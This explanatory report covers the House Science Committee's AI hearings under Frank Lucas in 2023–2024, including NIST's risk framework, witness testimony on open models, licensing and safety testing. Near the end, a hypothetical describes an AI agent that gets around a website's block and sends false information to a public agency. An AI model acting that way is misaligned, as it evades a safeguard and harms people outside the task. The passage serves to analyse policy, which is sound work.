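# The House Science Committee's AI hearings under Frank Lucas, 2023–2024

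## The committee and its powers over AI in early 2023

The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology (the House Science Committee) writes laws for the civilian science agencies of the US federal government. Frank Lucas, a Republican from Oklahoma, chaired it during the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). In those two years the committee held three hearings on artificial intelligence (AI) and a fourth on a federal standards agency that covered AI among other subjects. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and committees across Congress were also taking up AI. Members and witnesses argued about how to make AI systems safe without slowing the American companies that build them. In September 2024 the committee voted on a group of AI bills.

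As chairman, Lucas chose the subjects of hearings and decided when the committee would vote on bills. In the previous Congress he had been the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party), and he became chairman after Republicans won the House in November 2022. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, replaced him as ranking member. By June 2023 the committee had 21 Republicans, 18 Democrats and one empty seat.

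### What a hearing does

Lucas's first AI hearing, on 22 June 2023, followed the usual procedure. Beforehand, staff wrote members a ten-page briefing, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), with six broad questions, including one about the risks and opportunities of open-source AI and one about what would follow if the United States fell behind China. Each of the five witnesses submitted a written statement and then had five minutes to speak. Members took turns questioning them for five minutes each, and some sent further questions in writing after the hearing. The official transcript, the House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), includes an appendix with replies from four of the witnesses.

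A member who asks about chips, jobs and copyright in five minutes will get three short answers and probably no follow-up. The written statements and later replies are often the better guide to what a witness thinks.

Committee members hear from witnesses at a hearing but vote at a markup, where they amend a bill and decide whether to send it to the full House. The House Science Committee's *Committee Schedule* lists a markup of three bills on 21 June 2023 and the AI hearing the next morning. A bill that gets through markup still needs approval from the House and Senate and normally the president's signature. A witness's recommendation has no legal effect, and can become policy only if a member puts it in a bill or an agency adopts it without waiting for a law.

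### Science agencies, not AI companies

The House created the committee in 1958, in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik 1, and its business is still mostly government science. AIP's *House Science, Space, and Technology Committee*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics, names four bodies within its jurisdiction:

- the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research in every field except medicine;
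- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements, tests and technical standards;
- the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president;
- the space agency NASA.

The committee's authority over some other departments covers only their research and development. Of these, the Department of Energy matters most for AI because its laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

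None of these bodies licenses or fines AI developers, and NIST has no regulatory power. The House Science Committee (2024) described its job as overseeing federal research, writing laws for it and authorising its funding. An authorisation bill permits an agency to run a programme and often sets a spending limit, but the Appropriations Committee decides how much money the agency gets.

The Science Committee could tell NIST to work out how to test large AI models, fund university research on them, and authorise a shared supply of computing power for researchers, which was the idea behind the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). It could also summon agency officials and question them. If a member had proposed requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing a large model, the House would probably have sent most of the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which deals with consumer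 protection and interstate trade. Lucas said in June 2023 that he wanted "proper safeguards without overregulation", and there is no reason to doubt him, but a committee with this jurisdiction would have leaned towards research and standards whatever its chairman thought about regulation.

### The 2020 law and NIST's framework

Members of the committee had developed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which Congress passed as one division of that year's defence authorisation bill. In June 2023, Lucas described the Act as a national strategy to speed up investment in responsible AI research, development and standards. Lofgren also credited the committee with the Act, and said that AI was not new to its members. The Act placed no duties on AI companies, but it directed NIST to write a guide to managing the risks of AI, which became the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF).

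NIST began work on the framework in July 2021 and published it on 26 January 2023, after workshops, a public request for information and several drafts. Elham Tabassi, who led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, set out its main features for the committee that October. The framework is voluntary, according to Tabassi, in *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, and organisations of any size can use it, in any sector and for any application. It also has a definition of trustworthy AI, with seven parts. Such a system is:

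- valid and reliable;
- safe;
- secure and resilient;
- accountable and transparent;
- explainable and interpretable;
- privacy-enhanced;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST distinguishes between the terms in these pairs, even where they sound repetitive. A system is explainable if someone can describe how it works, and interpretable if its users can understand what its output means. A loan officer might know that a score of 540 means "refuse" without knowing how the model calculated it.

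The practical part of the framework has four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. For example, a bank could apply them to a model it wants to use to decide on personal loans.

Under *Govern*, the bank names an executive responsible for the model, decides who may switch it off, and sets rules for checking any software or data it buys. This work continues through the other three functions.

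*Map* means describing the situation the model will work in, including what the model is for, whom its mistakes would hurt and which laws apply, such as the US requirement that lenders give refused applicants reasons. Staff should also notice problems with the training data, which come from the bank's own past loans. If loan officers used to treat some neighbourhoods unfairly, the model may learn to do the same. The bank also never found out whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

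*Measure* means testing. Suppose the bank takes 2,000 past borrowers who all repaid, 1,000 from each of two districts, and runs their old applications through the model. The model approves 88% of them overall, but it wrongly refuses 8% in the north district and 16% in the south. Tabassi told the committee that accuracy figures alone are not enough to decide whether to deploy a system, because the tolerance for error has to shrink as the possible harm grows. The bank would need other tests for the other characteristics, such as whether the reasons it gives applicants match what actually affected their scores.

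*Manage* means deciding what to do about the results. The bank could remove an input such as the postcode and retrain the model, have a person review every refusal from the south district, or give up on the model. If it goes ahead, it records the remaining risk and keeps watching the figures after launch. If it later wants to use the same model for mortgages, it goes back to mapping, since the stakes and the applicants will be different.

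The AI RMF has no threshold at which the south district's 16% becomes unacceptable. The bank sets its own limit, and NIST will not check it. A financial regulator might, but under fair-lending law, which is outside the Science Committee's jurisdiction. The characteristics can also conflict. To find out whether a model is fair to a group, the bank has to know who belongs to that group, but its privacy staff may not want the bank to hold that information.

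Good tests also did not yet exist for much of what the framework covers, so an organisation could follow the AI RMF conscientiously and still be unable to complete its *measure* function. Tabassi called NIST's efforts at the time only a small portion of the research that testing trustworthy AI would require.

### The letter to the White House

On 19 January 2023, a week before NIST published the framework, Lucas defended it in a letter to Arati Prabhakar, the director of OSTP. In the letter, he and James Comer of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, objected to the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a non-binding document that OSTP had issued in October 2022.

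The Blueprint has five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. It covers much of the same ground as the AI RMF but focuses on the people affected by a system. In the loan example, the AI RMF gives the bank a procedure, while the Blueprint lists what the refused applicant should be able to expect. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2023) quoted some of the Blueprint's wording in a submission to OSTP, including the principle that people should know how and why an automated system reached a result that affects them.

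Lucas and Comer wrote that the Blueprint conflicted with NIST's framework "in numerous instances", including on the definition of AI and the principles of trustworthiness, MeriTalk reported. They feared the White House was sending "conflicting messages" about federal policy to companies, the public and other countries. They sent Prabhakar 17 questions and asked for answers by 31 January. The questions included whether OSTP had coordinated with NIST and whether it meant to promote the Blueprint as a model for federal, state and local governments (Edwards, 2023, *House Lawmakers Present List of Questions to OSTP*).

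They also objected to OSTP's process. They conceded that OSTP had collected comments for a year, but said NIST's process had been longer and more open, with multiple public drafts. In their view, practical technical guidance needed that kind of work, and OSTP had not done it.

The committee leaders had a point about definitions. FedScoop's *GOP House committee leaders probe ‘conflicting definitions’ in NIST AI framework* shows the two texts side by side. NIST's definition covers machine-based systems that generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Blueprint's covers any system that uses computation to help determine outcomes, as well as systems that collect data or simply interact with people. An online form that only gathers a loan applicant's details would seem to fall under the Blueprint's definition but not NIST's.

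The White House denied that this was a conflict. Alondra Nelson, a senior White House science official, said at the launch of the AI RMF that the two documents were complementary and that NIST had been "at the table" while OSTP wrote the Blueprint. FedScoop's *White House science adviser defends ‘conflicting’ AI frameworks released by Biden admin* made public Prabhakar's written reply, in which she said, "These documents are not contradictory." She argued that the Blueprint did not define AI because it covered the broader class of automated systems.

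Prabhakar seems to have been right on the narrow question of whether the two documents contradict each other. They differ in scope, but the bank in the example could follow both at once. Lucas's concern makes more sense as a worry about what might come later. Nicole Foster, who worked on AI policy at Amazon's cloud business, told FedScoop that the mismatch might not have massive implications while both texts were non-binding, but that definitions really matter once somebody attaches requirements or liability to them. An AI regulation expert, speaking anonymously, pointed to a more concrete gap in the Blueprint, which does not distinguish between a company that creates an AI system and one that deploys it. If the bank had bought its loan model from a supplier, it would be unclear which of the two owed the applicant an explanation.

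Lucas supported federal guidance on AI, but he wanted the government to have one such document, the one Congress had ordered. He told FedScoop that companies needed "useful tools" for developing AI in a trustworthy way, and that discrepancies between the AI RMF and other White House documents would confuse them.

### The hearings of 2023 and 2024

The committee had held hearings on AI in 2019 and 2022 under a Democratic chairwoman, Eddie Bernice Johnson of Texas. In his prepared text for the hearing on 22 June 2023, Lucas called it the first of several in the new Congress. All five witnesses came from outside the government: Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND, Shahin Farshchi of the investment firm Lux Capital, Clement Delangue of the open-source AI company Hugging Face, Rumman Chowdhury of Harvard, and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging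 Technology. Tabassi testified for NIST in October, at a joint hearing of two subcommittees.

The House Science Committee's *Hearings* pages list only two hearings with AI in the title from mid-July 2023 to the end of the Congress, one in October 2023 and one in February 2024. NIST appeared before the full committee in May 2024. After 19 September 2024, the committee held no hearings on any subject until 5 February 2025, in the next Congress.

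| Date | Title | Panel | Where AI came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2023 | Artificial Intelligence: Advancing Innovation Towards the National Interest | Full committee | Benefits and risks of AI, and what Congress should do |
| 18 October 2023 | Balancing Knowledge and Governance: Foundations for Effective Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence | Investigations and Oversight; Research and Technology (joint) | The AI RMF and research on trustworthy AI |
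| 6 February 2024 | Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries | Research and Technology; Energy (joint) | AI as a tool for federally funded science |
| 22 May 2024 | Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond | Full committee | NIST's AI work, as one priority among several |

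## Five witnesses on innovation and safety, June 2023

Lucas opened the hearing of 22 June 2023 by asking how Congress could support AI in a way that served the national interest. He was worried about China, and told members that nine of the ten universities that published the most AI papers were Chinese. The tenth was the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He wanted investment, a trained workforce and safeguards "without overregulation", but did not want to copy China's industrial policy. He also said that advances in AI did not have to come at the expense of safety. Lofgren was more open to new rules. According to the House Science Committee's transcript, she thought regulation might be necessary and hoped Congress would soon move from fact-finding to deciding what it could do.

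All five witnesses wanted the government to do something. They disagreed about whom it should check, and at what point.

### Checks on the largest models

Matheny wanted developers to look for dangers before they trained a very large model and again before they released it. Matheny (2023), in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, recommended that the government:

- pay for ambitious research, including general methods for testing AI systems and controls inside chips that would stop people training large models without safeguards;
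- speed up safety research with prizes, which pay only for results;
- ensure that developers assess risks before training, then run safety evaluations and red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or cause harm) before deployment;
- give NIST the resources to continue its work on the AI RMF and international standards;
- require companies to report very large computing clusters, training runs and models, and use federal contracts to make cloud providers and AI developers check who their customers are.

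His example thresholds for the three kinds of report were more than 1,000 AI chips in a cluster, more than 10^26 operations in a training run, and more than 100 billion parameters in a model. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

Matheny's three example limits would have covered quite different groups of developers. A company with 10,000 chips, each doing 4×10^14 useful operations a second, could do 4×10^18 a second in total and would need 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26. With 100,000 of the same chips it would need 29 days, and with 1,000, right at Matheny's limit for clusters, it would need almost eight years. The parameter limit was also much easier to cross than the operations limit. BLOOM, an open model that Hugging Face helped to build, has 176 billion parameters, but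 its developers used well under a hundredth of 10^26 operations to train it.

Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used 10^26 operations as a threshold for notifying the government and sharing safety test results. U.S. House members discussed these duties that December. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since put the same figure into state laws on the largest models.

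Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked whether the government should require its contractors to use the AI RMF. Matheny wanted to go further. Large cloud companies sell computing to the government, and he wanted those contracts to include a condition that the companies would pass on to everyone who used their chips to build AI. A start-up that rented chips from a federal contractor would then have to test its model, even if it had never sold anything to the government. Matheny compared this to the Common Rule, the federal policy that protects people who take part in research, which organisations with federal contracts also have to apply to their partners. His plan needed no new agency, but it would not have covered a company that owned its data centres and had no federal contracts.

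His argument for all this was partly commercial. Government testing had helped American aircraft and medicines win customers' trust, he said, and could do the same for AI. A serious accident, he added, could cause the United States to lose its lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power.

### Competition and openness

Farshchi and Delangue were more concerned about who could afford to build AI. According to the House Science Committee's briefing for members, training cost about $43,000 for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, $4 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and over $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Farshchi said developers of such models depended on computing from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Google and Microsoft were investing in AI start-ups on condition that the start-ups spent the money on the investor's computing. Farshchi compared this concentration to Standard Oil.

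Farshchi (2023), in *Written Testimony Before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology*, urged Congress to authorise and fund NAIRR, the proposed shared computing supply. He also wanted the government to make larger grants to the best researchers, as the Defense Department did, while the National Science Foundation spread its money more widely. He admitted that these two aims conflicted and asked Congress to pursue both. When Lofgren asked whether public computing could still catch up with the big companies, he thought it could, if the government built machines specifically for training large models.

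He also told Congress to question companies that used safety or competition as a reason for secrecy. Lux Capital had a financial interest in that argument because it had invested in Hugging Face and MosaicML, which both released open models. Farshchi disclosed both investments, and Lucas mentioned that Lux had led Hugging Face's latest funding round. The argument may still be right, but the committee heard the case for openness from Hugging Face's chief executive and one of his investors.

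Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share models and data. Delangue told members that it held over 200,000 open models, with 5,000 added in the previous week. *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023) argued that people outside a company can audit a system and reduce its risks if they have access to the model and its training data. Researchers at the University of Maryland, for example, had used OPT, an open language model from Meta, to study watermarking, which hides a pattern in AI-generated text so that software can recognise it.

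He also cited a Stanford study that compared AI developers' practices with the European Union's draft AI Act. BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, scored above 75%, while Anthropic and several others scored below 25%. The study is weaker evidence than the watermarking research because the Stanford researchers mostly graded what developers disclosed, and a developer could disclose everything about a model that was very good at writing malicious software.

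Delangue conceded that a fully open system can attract malicious actors. He recommended "ethical openness", which included detailed documentation, community moderation and restricted access to some models.

### Outside scrutiny and public understanding

Chowdhury had led Twitter's team on machine learning ethics and, before that, advised large companies on AI. She rejected the idea that governance slows innovation. "Brakes help you drive faster," she told the committee, because a driver who can stop in an emergency feels safe at higher speeds. She said that when her corporate clients decided against using an AI system, 99% of the time it was because they could not predict what it would do or were unsure whether it would break the law. The 99% is probably not a literal figure, but a cautious company probably would rather have a clear rule than guess.

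In *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing*, Chowdhury (2023) made four proposals. Independent researchers should get access to companies' models and data, as European law already provided for large online platforms. The government should fund outside red teaming and protect the people who do it from legal threats. It should set up an Office of Responsible Use of Technology to do research and lend expertise to existing regulators. It should also join a global body with some enforcement power to address problems too big for one country or company.

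Her proposal on legal protection addressed the risks that remained after the Justice Department changed its policy on charging security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. Companies could still sue researchers, and many state laws were vaguer than the federal one. A researcher who found a dangerous flaw in a chatbot without the company's permission might avoid prosecution but still be sued.

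Chowdhury described what outsiders found when her team at Twitter invited the public to look for problems in its photo-cropping algorithm. Adding a single dot to a picture could change the crop, and the algorithm tended to cut out people in camouflage. She was helping to organise a much larger exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference, where thousands of people would try to make leading companies' language models produce harmful content.

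Murdick put more weight on the people who use AI. He thought they needed to learn when to rely on a system and when to ignore it, so that they wouldn't follow a satnav into a lake or refuse tools that would save them time. *Written Testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023) proposed AI courses in schools, more training at community colleges and easier immigration for skilled workers. He also wanted a system for voluntary and mandatory reporting of harms caused by AI.

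He also wanted the government to check whether its own policies worked. Export controls on chips might slow China down, or they might hurt American chipmakers and encourage workarounds, and he said the government had no comprehensive way to find out.

Murdick wrote that China "isn't 10 feet tall" and that fear of it should not deter the United States from overseeing AI. In support, he claimed that deploying large language models was not a high priority for China because its leaders feared what the models might produce, but Chinese companies have since released some of the best in the world. They did so under strict rules on chatbot output, which if anything supports his main argument that a country can oversee AI and still make progress.

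### Regulating uses or testing models

Lucas asked Matheny whether the government should regulate particular uses of AI or broadly restrict its development. Many agencies could already regulate particular uses. The Department of Transportation, for instance, could set standards for self-driving cars. Matheny replied that with large foundation models (general-purpose models that people can adapt to many tasks), the government might not know enough in advance to specify the uses, so it needed developers to test the models themselves.

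Delangue preferred rules for particular uses and sectors. He compared AI to software, which is in so many products that regulating the risky ones makes more sense than regulating software in general.

His approach works well for a model that decides on loans, because financial regulators already know how to recognize an unfair refusal. It is harder to apply when a stranger asks a general-purpose chatbot to help break into a hospital's computers, because the stranger answers to no regulator and the developer never offered the model for that purpose. Testing is also limited, since nobody can try every request that millions of users might make. But Matheny wanted tests only for very large models, so almost all of the 200,000 models on Delangue's platform would have been unaffected. Rules for uses could coexist with tests for the largest models, and Murdick suggested something similar, with a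 new body to fill the gaps between existing regulators.

### Open release and American leadership

The sharper disagreement was over releasing large models openly. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, asked how the country could keep basic research open while limiting threats to national security. Matheny said the government should require red teaming and evaluation before anyone published or open-sourced the largest models, because afterwards "we're unable to take it back".

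A company that keeps a model on its own servers can block a user, fix a fault or withdraw the model. It loses that control once people have downloaded the weights, which are the model's trained parameters. Users can also retrain an open model to stop refusing dangerous requests.

Delangue told Babin that secrecy slowed the United States more than it slowed China. Lieu, who had studied computer science and generally supported open source, was not convinced. He asked how America could lead if its competitors could copy everything, and said he thought entrepreneurs came to the United States partly because its laws protected their inventions. Delangue replied that the country led because of open science, and that its lead had shrunk as research became less open. Even ChatGPT depended on the transformer, a design that Google researchers had published in 2017.

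Lieu said he had no objection to open research. He was asking about finished products, and Delangue did not really answer. A rival who downloads the weights gets a trained model without the data, chips and engineers needed to build one from a paper. Most of Delangue's examples were papers and programming tools, so they do little to show that America gains by giving away its largest trained models.

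The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are some months behind the best American ones. The think tank IFP described the early part of this shift in testimony to the committee in 2025, estimating that the most impressive advances by the Chinese company DeepSeek were about eight months behind the leading American models. It also said that DeepSeek relied heavily on American technology and that China was now distributing near-frontier models around the world for free.

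Delangue could reasonably argue that American companies stopped sharing their best models and China took their place, and Lieu that American technology helped a rival catch up. But Delangue's broader claim, that less openness means less American leadership, has not held up. The strongest models are still American, and their developers keep the weights private. He was more accurate about open models, which matter to any company or government that wants to run AI on its own computers. Hugging Face was still urging the White House to prioritise open source in March 2025, when it hosted over 1.5 million public models, according to AI News (2025).

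### Licences, registration and copyright

Lofgren asked the witnesses whether the government should license AI or register it. A licence would give a developer the government's permission to go ahead, while registration would only let the government know who is doing what, so it could oversee them and try to prevent harm. Lofgren leaned towards registration because she doubted that Congress knew enough to design a licensing system for models that even their creators did not fully understand.

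Chowdhury worried that strict licensing would stop students from experimenting. She suggested that it might apply only above a certain scale of impact, such as the number of people using a product. Matheny's thresholds were based on size instead, and the two approaches can lead to opposite results. A small model in a popular hiring app could affect millions of applicants, while a huge model could be dangerous before it had any customers.

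Lofgren also raised the idea of registering non-commercial researchers who wanted to test AI systems without breaking anti-hacking law. Chowdhury thought this would be a great start, provided that someone checked that their work stayed non-commercial. Murdick asked which agency would license AI software, who would pay, and how the government would stop large companies from gaining too much influence over the regulator.

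Matheny's reporting rule was close to registration for the largest developers. Officials learn from such a report that a model exists, but not whether it is safe. To issue a licence, they have to judge its safety, which requires reliable tests. Matheny had listed general methods of safety testing among his research "moonshots", so licensing officials in 2023 would have had to make judgements that nobody yet knew how to make well.

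Members spent a good deal of time on copyright. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought existing fair use doctrine could settle which works developers may train on without permission. Darrell Issa, another California Republican, objected that companies should not escape paying authors just because they had copied so much. Chowdhury told Lofgren that finding protected works in a model's training data after training was possible but difficult.

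### The word "trustworthy"

Obernolte disliked the term "trustworthy AI", which NIST and most of the witnesses used. AI was "just a piece of software", he said, and the word encouraged people to think of it as human. He had the same complaint about foreign governments that wanted AI to share their values. He thought lawmakers should name the properties they wanted, such as robustness or repeatability.

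Matheny answered that engineers use the word in a plain sense. People trust seatbelts and anti-lock brakes that are safe, reliable and robust in different conditions. Obernolte agreed that those properties could be measured, but thought the word was misleading.

Congress had good reason to want precise terms, though NIST had already divided "trustworthy" into seven parts. Some of them, including fairness and privacy, do not fit Matheny's comparison with a seatbelt. It is also not easy to describe AI entirely without human terms. One of Matheny's own research goals was to design agents that would "persistently follow a set of values in all situations". An engineer could rewrite that as a statement about behaviour, but would still have to choose which behaviour to test for.

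### Present harms and future dangers

Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican and emergency physician, read a statement about balancing innovation and security, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He asked what guardrails would keep people employed and safe, and mentioned the *Terminator* films. Chowdhury said such scenarios were very far away. She said faulty models were already causing people to lose medical care or insurance, and that an algorithm had wrongly kept people of colour off kidney transplant lists. She said Congress should concentrate on harms like these.

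Matheny's worries fell somewhere between her real examples and the fictional ones in the films. In April he had told a Senate Armed Services subcommittee that he lost sleep over AI being used to develop cyber weapons and bioweapons for which there were no reliable defences. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, now asked whether cybersecurity standards were ready for attacks that used AI. She pointed out that bad spelling often gives away a fraudulent email and that AI could easily correct it.

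"We're not equipped yet," Matheny said. Language models could write both convincing emails and computer code. He warned that they might one day produce capable cyber weapons cheaply, on a scale that even governments could not achieve at the time. He also thought AI could strengthen defences and wanted research that would give defenders the advantage.

Much of this warning has held up. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, for use in securing their software, because of a leap in its hacking ability. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

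In January 2026, Brian Babin, who succeeded Lucas as chairman, named AI-enabled cyberattacks among the national security risks from foreign AI in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at AI Hearing*. The House Science Committee's AI page also lists a statement he issued that September after a briefing on a cyber incident involving an AI agent.

This evidence supports Matheny's answer to Lucas about regulating uses. Mythos was a general-purpose model, and a regulator who looked only at its intended uses could easily have missed how it could help a hacker. The evidence does not establish that AI can produce cyber weapons on a scale beyond any government.

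## Risk management and NIST's safety research, October to December 2023

Several witnesses in June had asked for better tests of AI systems. On 18 October 2023 two subcommittees met to find out which tests existed and what it would take to develop the ones still missing. Jay Obernolte chaired the hearing with Mike Collins, a Georgia Republican. The House had no speaker at the time, and much of its other work had stopped.

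In the charter, a briefing for the hearing, House Science Committee staff wrote that NIST ran a well-established test of face recognition programs, but that nobody had standard tests for generative AI, which writes text or makes pictures. They also wrote that watermarks often disappeared when someone cropped or edited an image, and that auditors could not properly check a system for bias until people agreed on what counted as bias.

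In a written statement that the House Science Committee published, Lucas warned that a rush to regulate could harm innovation, and he thought the European Union was being too prescriptive. But he wrote that he was "not arguing that we shouldn't regulate the development of AI at all". He wanted Congress to work out any new requirements methodically and in the open.

He accused the Senate of making an "end run" around its own committees by holding confidential meetings with big technology companies. He also said the White House was issuing reports, bills of rights and executive orders "somewhat haphazardly" when it could have built on NIST's framework. He had a good point about the Senate, since a public hearing leaves testimony that anyone can check later. But his own method was slow. Biden signed a long executive order on AI twelve days after the hearing, and the committee did not vote on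 its main AI bills until the following September.

### Tests that did not exist yet

Face recognition illustrates Tabassi's warning that accuracy alone cannot show whether a system is fit to use. If a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every 10,000 comparisons, a thief who holds a stolen phone up to his face has a 1 in 10,000 chance of unlocking it. If the police use the same program to compare a suspect's picture with five million driving-licence photos, it will pick out about 500 innocent people. The program is equally accurate in both cases, but it is safe to rely on only for unlocking the phone.

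NIST had tested fingerprint systems since the 1960s, and by 2023 it also tested face and handwriting recognition, video analysis and search engines. Most of these tests have fairly clear right answers, such as whether two fingerprints come from the same finger. It is much harder to define right answers for a chatbot's advice to a patient.

Tabassi described several efforts to fill the gap. NIST had built Dioptra, free software that lets researchers try different attacks and defences on a model. About 1,000 people had joined a working group on generative AI, which was drafting guidelines on testing models before release, tracing where digital content came from, disclosing incidents and governing the systems. NIST still had to ask outsiders which harms its new evaluations should look for, and to work out what data the tests would need.

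She also said that most efforts to reduce bias dealt with data and algorithms and overlooked the people and institutions around them. Even if a bank trained its loan model on perfectly balanced data, its loan officers could treat applicants unfairly by overruling the model's refusals only for people they liked, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

Caleb Watney, co-chief executive of the Institute for Progress (IFP), did not expect companies to solve these problems unaided. Watney (2023), in *Written Testimony of Caleb Watney*, argued that they had more to gain from new products than from understanding how their models made decisions, and that they could publicise whichever benchmarks made their models look best. He wanted federal money for four kinds of research:

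- interpretability, the study of how models work inside, perhaps on the scale of the Human Genome Project;
- defensive cybersecurity, including better ways to protect model weights from thieves;
- benchmarks, with a public ranking like the one for NIST's face recognition test;
- methods of training models without direct access to people's private data.

The danger of theft was real. Watney quoted a recent interview in which Anthropic's chief executive admitted that a foreign state would succeed if it made stealing the company's weights its top priority. Watney hoped developers could eventually keep weights encrypted even while a model was running, so that a thief would need access to the hardware. The techniques were immature and made computing much less efficient, which is a reasonable case for public research.

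Companies will train their models for the test used in a public ranking, so NIST would have to keep changing the questions. A ranking run by NIST would still be better than letting each company evaluate its own models.

Watney also suggested that the National Science Foundation pool money with philanthropies and AI companies, and invite technical experts from industry to help judge grant applications. He thought OpenAI's $1 million grant programme for cyber defence was far too small. Such partnerships would bring in money and knowledge the government lacked, but would also give interested parties some influence over which research got done. By December, committee members were arguing with NIST about a similar problem.

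### Existing law and state law

Michael Kratsios, who had been chief technology officer of the United States under Trump, now worked for Scale AI, which tested or helped to train nearly all the leading language models. In *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*, Kratsios (2023) called for rules for particular uses of AI, with stricter testing where the risks were higher. For example, he thought the Food and Drug Administration should examine a medical diagnosis system much more closely than anyone needs to examine a program that recommends films.

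He wanted agencies to carry out existing laws before Congress passed new ones. He cited a Stanford study of 45 requirements in the AI in Government Act and two of Trump's executive orders, which found that agencies had implemented fewer than 40% of them. The study counted only what could be verified publicly in late 2022, so the true number may have been higher. But the Office of Management and Budget had still not published the guidance it owed agencies on buying and using AI.

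This was a fair criticism of the government but a weaker reason to delay new laws, because the requirements applied to agencies. The government could have met all 45 while a company released a dangerous model without testing it.

Kratsios also proposed that the Energy Department's national laboratories assess the risks of frontier models, the most advanced ones. He doesn't seem to have noticed that this fits awkwardly with regulating uses, since a laboratory that checks whether a model could help someone make a weapon is examining the model itself, regardless of the use its developer plans to sell it for. On this point he was closer to Matheny than to Delangue, although he did not propose requiring developers to take part.

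Scale stood to benefit from more testing of any kind. That August, over 2,000 people had used its platform to red-team eight leading language models at the DEF CON conference.

Under questioning from members, Kratsios said that Congress needed to override state AI laws, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals. His written testimony had not raised this. He pointed to California, where legislators had introduced a bill on transparency, liability and security, and argued that a patchwork of state laws slows the spread of new technology across the country. Obernolte said that differing state privacy laws had already complicated life for small businesses.

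That cost falls hardest on companies that cannot afford many lawyers. But Congress had no general AI law to replace the states' laws, and Kratsios was advising it not to hurry. If Congress had followed both pieces of advice in 2023, companies would have escaped state rules and waited years for federal ones. States kept legislating. Kratsios now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy.

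Obernolte asked Tabassi whether a regulator should learn everything about AI for itself or have businesses teach it best practices. She answered that NIST was not a regulator but could supply measurements and places to run tests, which would be crucial whatever rules Congress chose.

### Bender on automation and existential risk

Emily Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, objected to the term "artificial intelligence." Her objection went much further than Obernolte's complaint in June that the word "trustworthy" made software sound human. Bender (2023), in *Written Testimony of Emily M. Bender*, called AI a marketing term and preferred to talk about automation, so that people would ask what a company was automating, who benefited, who got hurt and which existing laws applied.

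She wanted the law to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an automated system or reading its output. She said developers should disclose a system's training data and performance. She also said that a person or organisation should always be accountable for the results, and that people harmed by a bad decision should be able to challenge it. She asked for federal funding for research on technology in the humanities and social sciences.

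Under Bender's proposals, a refused loan applicant would have known that a model was involved and had someone to complain to, which NIST's voluntary framework does not guarantee. Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked her how to reduce the bias that hurts low-income borrowers. Bender replied that "there's no such thing as an unbiased training data set". Good records of the data would at least let a bank consider whether it wanted a model to repeat the data's patterns.

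Bender then told members that discussion of malevolent thinking machines was "a deflection and a distraction". She argued that it deflected responsibility from the people who build and use AI systems, and distracted attention from surveillance, biased decisions and the exploitation of workers. She also thought people overestimated ChatGPT because they supplied the meaning themselves. It produced likely next words, and users read them as if somebody had meant them, much as people phrase their questions to suit the stock answers of a Magic 8 Ball toy.

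The comparison with the toy now looks weak, since no toy can write a working computer program. It also has little bearing on how dangerous a model is, because a program that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether or not it understands anything.

Bender was answering people who feared that AI would become sentient and turn on humanity. Watney instead feared that small groups of criminals might use advanced AI to paralyse regional electricity grids or hospital systems, and Matheny had given a similar warning about cyber weapons in June. Staff had also mentioned both immediate harms and long-term risks in the hearing charter. Bender offered no evidence that work on one takes attention from the other, and some research serves both. Better interpretability, for instance, might help explain why a model rejects a loan application as well as why it assists a hacker.

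Her claim about deflection is only partly right. Suppose a company lets an AI agent carry out a long task on the internet with little supervision. When a website blocks the agent, it should stop, but it gets around the restriction and ends up sending false information to a public agency.

Nobody at the company would have chosen that result. To prevent a repeat, engineers would have to study how the model behaves when something blocks its way. That would mean treating the technology as one source of potential harm, which Bender had called a deflection. But people would have chosen to connect the agent to the internet and leave it unsupervised, so Bender could fairly insist that the company be held responsible for the damage.

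This could happen without the agent being sentient or malevolent. Such a case would not settle whether AI could threaten humanity.

### The AI Safety Institute

Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023. Two days later the Department of Commerce (2023) said it would set up a US AI Safety Institute within NIST to help carry out the order. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England (Sandle and Shepardson, 2023, *US to launch its own AI safety institute*).

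The institute's main job was to evaluate the most advanced AI models. It would also help develop standards for testing models and for identifying AI-generated content, give researchers places to run tests, and work with a similar institute in Britain. Lucas had complained about executive orders, but this one gave a great deal of work to NIST, which he had defended all year.

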